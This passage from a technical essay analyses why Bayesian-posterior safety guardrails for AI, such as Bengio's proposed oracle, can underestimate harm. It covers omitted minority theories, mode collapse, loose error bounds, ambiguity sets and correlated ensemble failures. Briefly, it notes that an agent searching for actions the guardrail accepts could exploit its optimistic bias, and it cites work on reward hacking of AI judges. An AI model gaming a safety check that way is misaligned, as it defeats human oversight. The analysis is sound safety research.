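With C at 0.05, the guardrail should block the action. It still does with the q in the last column, but with the q that omits theory 3, it allows an action that has a 50% chance of causing harm. A bound that depends on minority theories can fail even when the average error is small, because the entire error may come from omitting the one theory that matters.

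The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another name for relative entropy, gives no warning either if it is measured in the usual direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q(i)\,\ln\frac{q(i)}{P(i)}$$

A theory with no weight under q adds nothing to this sum. If q leaves out a theory of weight w and shares that weight proportionally among the others, the divergence is −ln(1 − w), which is 0.0202 here. The reverse divergence, KL(P‖q), is infinite because P gives weight to a theory that q rules out. That would be a clear warning, but calculating it requires P.

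### Measuring the error by the decision

Another approach measures the error by its effect on the decision. Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, considers decisions that minimise expected loss. An approximation q is adequate if the action it recommends has an expected loss, under P, within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. The "repair radius" of an inadequate q is the smallest KL change that would lead to an acceptable action, and the "failure radius" of an adequate q is the smallest KL change that would lead to an unacceptable one.

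To apply this to a guardrail, suppose harm carries a loss of 1 and blocking an action carries a loss of C. Minimising expected loss then means blocking whenever the average harm exceeds C. If C is 0.05, the guardrail allows the action under both the exact average of 0.0135 and the approximate average of 0.0036, so the q without theory 3 counts as perfectly adequate by Plummer's measure. That measure suits a guardrail that uses the average, but it misses the failure here because a guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory isn't minimising expected loss.

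If C is 0.012 instead, the average under P blocks the action and the average under q allows it. The repair radius is then infinite, because every distribution at a finite KL distance from q, in Plummer's direction, also gives theory 3 no weight, so its average harm can't exceed 0.01. Ambiguity sets that use the same distance have the same problem. A developer who knows only q can't calculate either radius, because both depend on which actions are acceptable under P.

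### How training loses minority theories

Variational inference usually minimises KL(q‖P), the direction that hardly penalises omissions. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) says it does not penalise q for missing regions of high posterior density. That is slightly exaggerated, since omitting theory 3 raises the divergence by 0.02. But omitting a theory at the minimum weight of 0.0005 would raise it by only 0.0005, which could easily be lost in training noise. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) reports that networks trained this way often cover only a handful of the posterior's peaks, even when they could represent more.

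Mean-field variational inference, a popular method, can omit plausible theories even when training succeeds, because it treats the unknown quantities as independent. Suppose the plausible theories about a chemical plant fall into two groups, one with high corrosion and a high leak rate and the other with low corrosion and a low leak rate. If q gave weight to both groups, independence would force it to also give weight to high corrosion with a low leak rate. P rules that combination out, so KL(q‖P) would be infinite. The best available q therefore covers only one group.

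*Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) proves this and extends it to groups that overlap slightly. If the method can fit both groups equally well, q ends up on the one with more posterior weight. When one group has nearly all the weight, q misses the other completely. The result doesn't depend on the algorithm, so more computation would only bring q closer to an optimum that leaves out the smaller group. Sheng and colleagues propose rotating the coordinates before fitting, which helps with two groups, but they leave a general remedy for more than two to future work.

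A flexible neural network can represent both groups, but it may still fail to learn one of them. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are a family of amortized methods that build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to a given score. If the score is prior × likelihood, the network samples theories from the posterior. The training loss is zero everywhere only when the sampling is exactly right, but in practice developers see a small positive average. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, work out what such an average implies:

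$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{2R\,\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the average loss on the training samples, and c measures the total disagreement between the network's sampling process and the correct one. The coverage ratio R is the largest value, across all places, of a place's share of the disagreement divided by how often training samples it. If training never visits a place where the two processes disagree, R is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

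In the three-theory example, suppose the network produces theory 3 with a probability of one in a million instead of 2%, and the other two in the correct proportion. If the training samples come from the network itself, the average loss can be as low as 0.00005, which looks like nearly perfect training. But R is 500,000, and the bound is 0.28, while the true value is 0.20. If training had sampled the three theories equally often, the average loss would have been about 16, which would have made the problem obvious.

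Developers can't sample 10⁹⁰ theories equally often, and they can't calculate R without knowing where q and P disagree. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining the distribution of the disagreement is "infeasible in practice". *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives earlier bounds that depend on the largest error over any complete sequence of steps, and says they are often impractical for measuring how close the network is to its target.

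### Searching for the most alarming theory

Even with exact weights, the guardrail has to find the highest harm probability in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The required sample sizes show why. With perfect samples from P, about 18,400 draws are enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many theories there are. But a 95% chance of drawing one particular theory takes about 60,000 draws if its weight is 0.00005, and about 10⁹² if its weight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹².

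A search that examines only some of the theories has an error in a known direction. If S is the part of the plausible set I that it has examined, then

$$\max_{i \in S} h_i \;\le\; \max_{i \in I} h_i$$

The search therefore gives a lower bound on the figure the guardrail needs, and a guardrail that relies on it errs on the unsafe side. Finding a plausible theory that predicts serious harm is enough to justify blocking the action, but if the search finds none, the action may be safe or the search may have stopped too soon.

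An incomplete search errs on the safe side in one respect. Suppose the system calculates prior × likelihood exactly for each theory it finds, but sums the denominator of Bayes' rule over only those theories. The denominator is then too small and every weight too large, so the system will never wrongly dismiss a theory it has found for having a weight below α, and the danger comes entirely from theories it hasn't found.

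Bengio suggests making the search more efficient by sampling theories on the assumption that harm occurs. In the three-theory example, this multiplies each weight by the theory's harm probability, so theory 3 makes up 74% of the samples instead of 2%. But this can't recover a theory that the network has missed, because the same network supplies these probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest annealing, which uses a "temperature" to flatten the distribution at first and then sharpens it gradually. For example, taking the square root of each weight and rescaling raises theory 3 from 2% to 9.4%. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) supports the idea in a simple case. When the target has two bell-shaped peaks and the approximation can represent both, a suitable schedule prevents the loss of a peak, even where ordinary training would inevitably lose one.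 This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what schedule would work for a space of programs, or whether a search has found every peak.

To err on the safe side, the system needs an upper bound on the maximum. A relaxation provides one by dropping some of the conditions a theory has to meet, which can make the maximum easier to calculate and can never lower it. Branch and bound applies such bounds to groups of theories. Suppose a developer can prove that no theory in one group predicts more than 3% harm and that none in a second group predicts more than 80%. With C at 5%, the system can ignore the first group, but it has to block the action unless splitting the second group into smaller ones lowers its bound enough. If the worst theory in the second group predicts only 2%, the block is a false alarm that more computation could remove.

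Stopping branch and bound early reduces the system's usefulness but not its safety, whereas stopping a heuristic search early reduces safety instead. However, branch and bound needs a limit that holds for every theory in a group, including those nobody has examined. Such limits are likely to be loose for theories written as arbitrary programs, because programs that begin the same way can make very different predictions.

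### Does more computation solve the problem?

When Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, posted Bengio's summary of it on the Alignment Forum, he wrote that he expected most readers to ask whether obtaining the Bayesian oracle was the hard part, especially since estimating harm might require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it internally represents as true). He answered "yes, I think so", and thought Bengio would probably agree. He described the goal as a safety case that involves proofs, rather than a formal proof of safety.

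Bengio's summary gives a partial answer. He writes that neural estimators can converge towards the true posterior as computation increases, and that this requires "only" unlimited computation, not unlimited data. Extra computing power could therefore make the safety bounds tighter, even though more powerful systems are more dangerous in most accounts of AI catastrophe.

Convergence is a good reason to research the approach, but it doesn't show whether the error will fall below 0.00005 within a day or take longer than the age of the universe. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues assume convergence without giving a rate, and leave quantifying "computational uncertainty" to future work. The convergence they assume is also in the proportion of questions answered accurately, so at any finite stage it allows large errors on a few questions.

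The errors may also be biased. The abstract of Bengio's Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, raises the question of whether the optimisation used to train the posterior could create loopholes "with an optimistic bias regarding harm". If so, a system could underestimate danger until it converges. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept could make this worse.

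Nguyen, Westerhout and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency of variational approximations under bounded Kullback–Leibler divergence* that if P concentrates on the truth as data accumulate, and KL(q‖P) stays below some fixed limit, then q concentrates on the truth too. The limit doesn't have to be small, which makes the condition easier to meet but weakens it as a safeguard. With a limit of 5, q could give the true theory no weight until P gave it more than 99.3%. The result doesn't apply when P never concentrates on the truth, which can happen when the data are not independent.

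Hu and colleagues do provide a rate for GFlowNets. After T training steps, the expected sum of the two KL divergences is at most of the order of

$$\bar\epsilon + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The term ε̄ is a residual error that doesn't show up in the gradient because of how the network represents its solution. It is zero for a table with a separate entry for every case, but a table can't cover 10⁹⁰ theories. The rate also requires the coverage ratio to stay bounded throughout training, along with several conditions on the smoothness of the loss and how the training samples change.

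By a rough calculation, this rate could make a guarantee feasible in the toy experiment with 1,024 theories, but not for a 300-bit theory. Each theory adds (P − q) ln(P/q) to the sum of the two divergences, where P is its exact weight and q its approximate weight. This term is never negative. If the true theory's approximate weight were less than a tenth of its exact weight, it alone would add more than 2.07 times the exact weight. So in the toy experiment, a sum below 0.0001 would guarantee that dividing α by ten is enough. If the residual were zero and the unknown constant in front of 1/√T were 1, the expected sum would reach that level after about 10⁸ steps. For a 300-bit theory, the same calculation gives more than 10¹⁸² steps.

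## Can a set of distributions around the approximate posterior absorb its error?

To allow for error in q, a guardrail can compute the average harm under every distribution within some margin of q and use the highest average. These distributions form an ambiguity set. If the set contains P, the highest average is at least the average under P, even if q is badly wrong.

Statisticians call this approach robust Bayesian analysis. It began in the 1950s with doubts about the prior. Because analysts cannot state their prior beliefs exactly, they report the range of answers over all priors close to the stated one. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, apply the idea to the whole posterior, partly because of the growing use of approximate methods such as variational inference, which they describe as misspecified by design.

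### Three shapes for the set

The simplest set assumes that a fraction ε of q's weight may belong anywhere. Its members are the mixtures (1 − ε)q + εr, where r can be any distribution over theories. Write q(H) for the average harm under q. The worst r predicts certain harm, so the highest average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q(H) + \varepsilon$$

With q(H) = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.011. It is never below ε, so a guardrail whose threshold C is below ε will block everything.

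This contamination set works well when q omits theories but badly when q includes spurious ones. Every distribution in the set gives each theory at least 1 − ε times the weight that q gives it, so if q gives 40% to a theory that has no weight under P, the set can't contain P unless ε is 1.

A KL ball contains every distribution p for which KL(p‖q) is at most a radius ρ. The highest average harm in the ball has a dual form, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over one positive number γ:

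$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\le\rho}\ \sum_i p(i)\,h_i \;=\; \inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \gamma \ln \sum_i q(i)\,e^{h_i/\gamma}\Big\}$$

Every γ gives an upper bound, so stopping this search early errs on the safe side, provided the sum over theories is exact.

If each theory says either that harm is certain or that it is impossible, the worst case is the largest p(H) that satisfies

$$p(H)\ln\frac{p(H)}{q(H)} + (1-p(H))\ln\frac{1-p(H)}{1-q(H)} \;\le\; \rho$$

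With q(H) = 0.001 and a radius of ρ = 0.01, the largest probability of H in the ball is about 0.008. This figure is also an upper limit when theories give probabilities between 0 and 1. The ball raises very small estimates by a much larger factor. With the same radius, an estimate of one in a million rises to about one in 640. To keep the raised value below two in a million, the radius has to be below 4 × 10⁻⁷.

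A Wasserstein ball limits how far weight can move. The distance between two distributions is the cheapest way of turning one into the other, where moving weight costs the amount moved times the distance it travels. The designer therefore has to supply a distance d(i, j) between every pair of theories. The highest average harm is then

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \sum_i q(i)\,\max_j\big[h_j - \lambda\, d(i,j)\big]\Big\}$$

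If the harm probability changes by at most L per unit of distance, this is at most q(H) + Lρ. The limit is useful when theories differ only in a number, such as a leak rate, and nearby leak rates imply similar danger.

Programs have no such natural distance. Suppose the designer measures the distance between two programs by the number of bits that have to change to turn one into the other. As in the earlier example of an alarmist theory, ten extra bits can turn a harmless theory into one that predicts disaster from the next action. A ball of radius ρ then includes a distribution with a fraction ρ/10 of the weight moved to theories that predict certain harm, so it is at least as pessimistic as a contamination set with ε = ρ/10.

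### Can the set restore a missing theory?

In the three-theory example, a q that omits theory 3, the true theory, lowers the average harm from 0.0135 to 0.0036. The table shows how large each set must be to contain P, and the highest average harm in a set of that size. The Wasserstein row assumes the theories lie on a line, one unit apart. The contamination and KL(q‖p) rows allow for an unknown theory that predicts that harm is certain.

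| Set around q | Smallest size that contains P | Highest average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | ε = 0.02 | 0.0235 |
| KL(p‖q) ≤ ρ | No finite radius | At most 0.01 at any radius |
| KL(q‖p) ≤ ρ | ρ = 0.0202 | 0.0235 |
| Wasserstein | ρ = 0.034 | 0.0204 |

As with Plummer's repair radius, no finite KL distance reaches a theory to which q gives no weight. Watson and Holmes show this in the formula for the worst distribution in the ball:

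$$p(i) \;\propto\; q(i)\,e^{\lambda h_i}$$

The exponential factor gives more weight to theories that predict a higher chance of harm, and λ grows with the radius. But if q(i) is zero, p(i) is zero too, so a larger radius only moves weight from theory 1 to theory 2, which predicts a 1% chance of harm.

Even when q gives every theory some weight, a small KL ball around q adds little caution if the theories with most of the weight agree on the probability of harm. The highest harm probability under any distribution in a ball of radius ρ is roughly q(H) + √(2ρV), where V is the variance of the harm probability across theories under q. If q puts nearly all its weight on one group of theories that all give the action a low probability of harm, V is close to zero, so the ball adds almost no caution when it is most needed.

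Reversing the divergence solves this in principle. The ball KL(q‖p) ≤ ρ lets p give up to 1 − e^(−ρ) of its weight to theories that q has missed, so the ball behaves much like a contamination set. Watson and Holmes discuss this version in an appendix and find no closed formula for the worst distribution. Their numerical method draws a sample from the original distribution and reweights the sampled points, so it can't restore a theory missing from the sample, even though the ball allows that theory to have weight.

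Sampling also limits the usual ball. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that once the radius exceeds the logarithm of the number of samples, the worst case is the worst sample, so increasing the radius further has no effect. With 50 samples, this threshold is 3.91. Even 50 perfect samples from P have a 36% chance of missing theory 3.

### Where does the radius come from?

To be sure that the set contains P, a designer needs a certified error bound. Without one, the radius is a guess.

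Watson and Holmes consider how to choose the radius of a KL ball an open problem. One of their suggestions is to stop increasing the radius once 1% of the samples carry 99% of the weight. That happens at a radius of about 4.5, where an estimated 0.1% probability of harm could rise to almost 75%.

The choice of set can also reverse a decision. Watson and Holmes tested a published model with 28 parameters that compares a vaccination programme with the status quo. The status quo had a slightly lower expected loss but more variable losses, so vaccination looked better under the worst-case weights in even a very small KL ball. When they reweighted the posterior samples at random instead, vaccination never became more likely than the status quo to be the better option.

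Robert and Rousseau (2016), in their published reply *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, object that KL neighbourhoods are too abstract for anyone to judge a sensible radius by intuition. They also warn that a fixed radius gives a "(probably) fake impression of robustness" when there is a lot of data. Suppose the posterior for a leak rate is normal with standard deviation s. A KL neighbourhood of radius ρ lets its mean move by at most s√(2ρ), which is 0.14 standard deviations when ρ is 0.01. As data accumulate, s shrinks and so does the permitted movement, even if the model is badly wrong. Variational methods that make s too small would also reduce the permitted movement.

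Other researchers set the radius from the posterior. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) chooses the smallest radius at which the set contains the unknown parameters with a required posterior probability. This is reasonable if the posterior is exact. But if a program computes this probability from the approximate posterior q, a theory that q has missed gets no weight, so the set can appear large enough even if it excludes that theory.

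#### Computing a radius

Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, come closest to calculating the radius. Their method uses two quantities that variational inference already provides. The ELBO is a lower bound on the logarithm of the denominator in Bayes' rule, and the CUBO is an upper bound. The gap between them limits the error:

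$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q) \;\le\; 2\,(\mathrm{CUBO} - \mathrm{ELBO})$$

This is the direction that the usual KL ball needs, so the right-hand side could serve as its radius. Huggins and colleagues combine it with a measure of how widely q is spread, c, to bound the Wasserstein distance:

$$W_2(q,P) \;\le\; c\,\big(e^{2(\mathrm{CUBO}-\mathrm{ELBO})}-1\big)^{1/4}$$

They prefer the Wasserstein distance because an approximation's error can be large even when its KL divergence is small. For example, they construct pairs of distributions whose KL divergence is below 0.9 but whose means are arbitrarily many standard deviations apart.

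They tested the bounds on small problems. One estimates the effect of a treatment in eight schools and has ten unknown quantities on a scale of about 10. They compared q with a long MCMC run. The Wasserstein bound was 983 with a poor choice of coordinates and 15 with a better one, while the actual errors in the mean were 0.10 and 0.14 respectively. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how loose the bounds are, because they also cover errors in the spread, which were much larger for the poor coordinates. The larger bound did belong to the worse approximation. In another test, the bounds exposed a poor approximation that was acceptable according to k̂, a popular diagnostic.

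A bound of 15 is still too large for most guardrails. To keep the added harm Lρ below 0.05, the harm probability could change by at most 0.33 percentage points per unit. The corresponding KL radius in the eight-schools test was 1.6, which would raise an estimated harm probability of 0.1% to 32%. The best result was a KL radius of 0.006, for a regression with two unknown coefficients and 25 data points. That radius would raise an estimate of 0.1% to about 0.6%, so a certified radius can be practical when the problem is small and q has a suitable shape.

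The bounds require q to give weight everywhere that P does. Huggins and colleagues use heavy-tailed distributions to help ensure this, but they also have to estimate the CUBO by sampling from q, and that estimate can fail in the most dangerous case. The earlier q gives theory 3 a weight of one in a million instead of 2%, so the true value of 2(CUBO − ELBO) is about 6. But 1,000 samples from q have a 99.9% chance of missing theory 3. If they miss it, the estimated CUBO and ELBO are equal, because the ratio of prior × likelihood to q is the same for the other two theories, and the estimated error is zero. The theorem is still correct, but the program hasn't computed the quantity that the theorem requires. To bound the sampling error, a developer would need an upper limit on this ratio for theories missing from the sample.

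### Sets of outcomes

An ambiguity set can also contain distributions over outcomes instead of theories. In *distributionally robust optimisation*, a decision-maker chooses the action with the best worst case over such a set. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) builds two kinds of set from a posterior.

One such set is a KL ball around the posterior prediction. For a guardrail, the only outcome that matters is whether harm occurs, so the binary formula applies. The ball can contain the exact average harm probability even if q has missed a theory, as long as q gives harm some probability. In the three-theory example, q(H) is 0.0036 without theory 3, and a radius of 0.0081 is enough to reach the exact average of 0.0135. A KL ball of distributions over theories could not reach that average at any radius. But the designer still has to know how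 large a radius to use. Reaching theory 3's harm probability of 50% would take a radius of 2.13, which would also raise a harm estimate of one in a million to 19%.

The other set contains every outcome distribution Q whose average divergence from the theories is small:

$$\sum_i P(i)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{theory } i) \;\le\; \rho$$

This formula suits continuous quantities such as demand for a product, but it is dangerous for a guardrail. If any theory with positive weight assigns harm zero probability, every Q that allows harm has infinite divergence from that theory and is excluded from the set, so a single theory can remove every warning. Even without such a theory, the set is centred on a kind of geometric average, which reduces the influence of a minority of theories that assign harm a high probability. In the three-theory example, using the exact P, the centre is 0.0022. With a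 radius of 0.02, the highest harm probability in the set is 0.0082, which is below the ordinary average of 0.0135, so using the set would make the guardrail less cautious than using that average.

Dellaporta and colleagues designed their sets to avoid overoptimistic decisions when data are scarce or the model is wrong, not to absorb error in an approximate posterior. Their main results concern families of models whose posterior has an exact formula. In a problem about how much stock to order before demand is known, their method gave a better trade-off between average cost and variability than the earlier method from *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) when both used few samples. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* found that its method did better than Wasserstein sets around the raw data when the model family was right, but worse when the family was wrong. Neither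 result tests how well a set compensates for inference error.

More data won't necessarily make up for a wrong model either. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) measures how much the expected cost can rise if an adversary changes the posterior or the likelihood. As the posterior narrows, sensitivity to it disappears, but sensitivity to the likelihood remains. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) therefore separates uncertainty about the model family from uncertainty about which member is right. A guardrail with an approximate posterior is subject to both kinds of uncertainty as well as inference error, and one radius would have to cover all three.

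### Conservative claims about software

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a similar problem on a smaller scale. An expert may be confident that a program rarely fails, but can't rule out having overlooked something. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines which claims about dependability such a belief can support. The approach is now called conservative Bayesian inference.

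Suppose the expert believes with probability 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, and says nothing else. The worst belief consistent with this puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of y and probability x on certain failure. The probability that the program fails next time is then

$$(1-x)\,y + x \;=\; x + y - xy$$

An expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 can therefore claim only that the probability of failure on the next use is about one in 100. Almost all of that probability comes from the 1% doubt. To claim one in 1,000, the expert would need to be 99.9% confident.

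This is the contamination formula, with x in place of ε and y in place of q(H). It also applies to doubts about inference. If developers are 99% confident that their algorithm has found every important theory, and it estimates a harm probability of one in a million, they can claim only a harm probability of about one in 100. To claim one in a million, they would need more than 99.9999% confidence in the algorithm, and they can't get that from its success on a handful of test problems.

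Testing can make a conservative claim much stronger. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the assessor specifies only part of the prior, then calculates the weakest support that any compatible prior gives to the claim after the tests. For the same expert, if each use fails independently with the same unknown probability, the worst-case probability that the next use fails drops from 0.01 before testing to about 0.00036 after ten uses without failure, and to about 0.000014 after 1,000. It drops because the worst prior before testing puts its 1% on certain failure, which a single success rules out.

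*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out such worst cases explicitly for several collections of possible inference problems. These calculations have no inference error to absorb, because the model has one unknown number and the worst prior can be found exactly. The improvement with testing also depends on the next use resembling the previous ones. A guardrail has to allow for theories in which 1,000 harmless actions are no evidence about the next, and it can't rely on catastrophes as routine test results.

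### The average under P or the harm under the true theory?

None of the sets in the table would have made the guardrail block the action. Three of them contain P and so bound its average harm, but their worst cases are all below the threshold of 0.05, while the true harm probability is 0.5. A set just large enough to cover the inference error bounds only the average harm under P, which is itself too low. The contamination set would need an ε of about 0.5 to reach the true probability, and the guardrail would then block every action.

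A much larger KL ball can cover the true theory, if q gives that theory enough weight. A distribution that puts all its weight on theory i has a divergence of −ln q(i) from q, so a ball of radius ln(1/α) contains such a distribution for every theory with a weight of at least α. Using the highest average harm probability in the ball is therefore at least as cautious as taking the highest harm probability among those theories directly. With α at 0.0004, the radius is 7.8, hundreds of times larger than the radii that would cover small inference errors.

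*Imprecise probability* represents beliefs by a set of distributions and reports upper and lower probabilities instead of a single number. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI allows this, because a guarantee may rest on one world model, a set of them or a distribution over them. If a set of world models contains the true one, a verifier that checks an action against every model in the set bounds the probability of harm under the true model. Checking every distribution within some radius of q bounds only the average probability of harm across models, unless the radius is large enough to include the distribution that puts all its probability on the true model. That requires q(i*) to be at least α, the same condition as for the plausible set.

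## What can agreement among separate inference runs show?

Developers who can't calculate a radius for an ambiguity set can still look for errors by running the inference several times and comparing the results, as practitioners do with MCMC walks. Developers can make the same comparison with any inference method, and can also compare the estimates of harm directly.

A guardrail can treat the spread of the runs' estimates as a measure of uncertainty and block the action when it is too wide, or it can act on the highest estimate. The highest estimate is safe if at least one run's estimate is not too low. More generally, the sth highest estimate is safe if at least s of the estimates are not too low, so a designer who trusts more of the runs can ignore more of the highest estimates.

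In the three-theory example, even the exact average harm was below the threshold, so a guardrail that used the highest average from any number of perfect runs would still allow the dangerous action. Each run should instead report the highest harm probability in its own plausible set. The guardrail then accounts for the true theory if that theory has a weight of at least α in just one run.

### What can differ between runs

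| What differs | Error that disagreement can reveal | Error that the runs can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | A search that got stuck on one group of theories | Any bias of the algorithm |
| Algorithm | A bias of one method | Theories that every method finds hard to reach |
| Subset of the data | Reliance on a few observations | Dangers that left no trace in the data |
| Prior or set of theories | Reliance on one modelling choice | A truth missing from every set |

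Changing only the seed between runs is the easiest option, but it reveals the least. If the best mean-field approximation leaves out a group of theories, as Sheng and colleagues showed it can, every run that reaches that approximation will leave out the same group.

Changing the data or the prior also changes P, so runs can disagree without any inference error. In the chemical plant, a run whose data subset lacks the odd dip in pressure would use only the prior weights and correctly calculate a harm probability of 3.5%. A run that includes the dip would correctly calculate 12.2%. This disagreement is still useful because it shows how much the harm probability depends on one gauge reading, but it doesn't measure the distance between q and P.

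### When all the runs miss the same theory

Suppose each of five runs has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous group of theories. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. Now suppose that one time in ten, a common cause makes every run miss it, perhaps because nothing in the training data mentions that kind of accident. For each run to keep its overall 30% chance of a miss, it must miss the group 22% of the time when the common cause is absent. The chance that all five miss it is then

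$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.222^5 \approx 0.10$$

This is about 40 times higher, although each run on its own is exactly as reliable as before. Twelve runs would bring the chance below one in a million if misses were independent, but no number of runs can bring it below one in ten with the common cause.

More runs also produce more false alarms. If each run has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting serious harm, at least one of the five will do so 23% of the time. Using the second-highest estimate instead of the highest reduces this to 2.3%, but it also makes overlooking the danger more likely. If misses are independent, that chance rises from 0.24% to 3.1%. With the common cause, it rises only from 10% to 11%, because no voting rule could prevent most of those misses.

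The spread of the estimates has the same blind spot. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses groups of AI judges that score another system's outputs. If the errors of J judges have a variance of σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected disagreement is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

If the errors are zero on average, the expected squared error of the judges' mean score is σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. For five judges with σ² equal to 1, raising the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.9 reduces the disagreement from 0.8 to 0.08 but increases the squared error from 0.2 to 0.92. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* concludes that the scores alone can't identify a shared error that varies between responses, so finding it requires an outside reference or further assumptions.

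### Why counting runs doesn't give a theory's weight

How often a search ends at a theory depends on where the search starts and how easy the theory is to reach. So if three of ten runs find a theory that predicts disaster, that alone doesn't justify giving the theory a weight of 30%.

Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, give an example with 30 data points drawn from two clusters, centred near 5 and −5. The model correctly assumes that two-thirds of the points come from the first cluster, but has to infer the two centres. The posterior has one peak at the right centres and another with the centres swapped. Four of eight MCMC chains became trapped in the swapped peak, so counting chains would give it 50% of the posterior weight. If 20 of the points came from the larger cluster, as expected, its actual weight is only about 0.1%, because the correct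 assignment fits the data 2¹⁰ times better.

Yao and colleagues propose weighting the chains by a different method, called stacking. It tests how well each chain predicts data points left out of the calculation, then chooses the weights that give the best combined prediction. In another example, half the data lie around 10 and half around −10, but the model allows only one centre. The exact posterior puts almost all its weight on one side, much as the posterior in the earlier coin example can concentrate on one of two equally wrong theories. Stacking gives that side a weight of 0.52 and predicts the data much better.

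Stacking can therefore help when no theory is true, but its weights aren't posterior weights, so the theorem about the plausible set doesn't apply to them. Stacking's goal is also poorly suited to rare dangers. Yao and colleagues see no need to find several peaks that make identical predictions, and they stop adding chains when the predictions stop improving. Two theories can predict the same routine data but differ on whether the next action causes an explosion, so this rule could end the search before it finds the second theory.

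For individual theories, such as programs, a simpler solution is to multiply the prior of each theory found by its likelihood and compare the results, regardless of how many runs found each one. For a peak that covers a continuous range of parameters, this requires integrating the product over the whole peak, which is much harder. Neither calculation reveals theories that every run has missed, and Yao and colleagues warn that covering all the possibilities is essentially impossible for combinatorial problems.

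### How close deep ensembles come to the posterior

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of a neural network, each trained from different random starting weights. Researchers have used deep ensembles since 2017 to estimate uncertainty without much compute, but for several years they had little idea how closely the results matched a true posterior.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) built a reference by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an accurate but very computationally intensive form of MCMC, on 512 specialised chips. For a network that classifies small photographs, they compared the reference with an ensemble of 50 networks. They also compared one HMC chain with the other two to measure how much the reference varied between chains.

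| | Same top answer, normal images | Total variation distance | Same top answer, corrupted images | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The ensemble came much closer to the HMC reference than a single network did, and closer than mean-field variational inference. But its predictions were more confident than HMC's, so a guardrail that used it could give too little weight to a minority warning. The ensemble was furthest from the reference on the unfamiliar images, yet it classified them more accurately than HMC did (77% against 71%), so being closer to P doesn't guarantee being closer to the truth.

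The HMC reference has no certificate of accuracy either. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that HMC may have missed regions containing most of the posterior, and *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that later researchers questioned whether the chains had explored it fully. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) found that adding randomness to the individual networks can bring an ensemble closer to the reference in a number of settings. Adding more ordinary networks won't close the gap. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a deep ensemble would not converge to the posterior even with infinitely many members, because each member settles on a single peak.

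*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks trained for amortized inference, the family of methods proposed for the Scientist AI. At every network size, the ensembles predicted better than their average member, and they achieved most of the improvement available from more elaborate methods. These results are a good reason to train several networks, but scores averaged over many predictions are weak evidence about whether the networks have missed a rare, dangerous theory.

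### Programs written by separate people

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voting system uses the majority's output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently, an assumption software engineers tested long before neural networks made it popular.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million test cases. Another version, which had already gone through several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

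Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Two programs from different universities failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected under independence.

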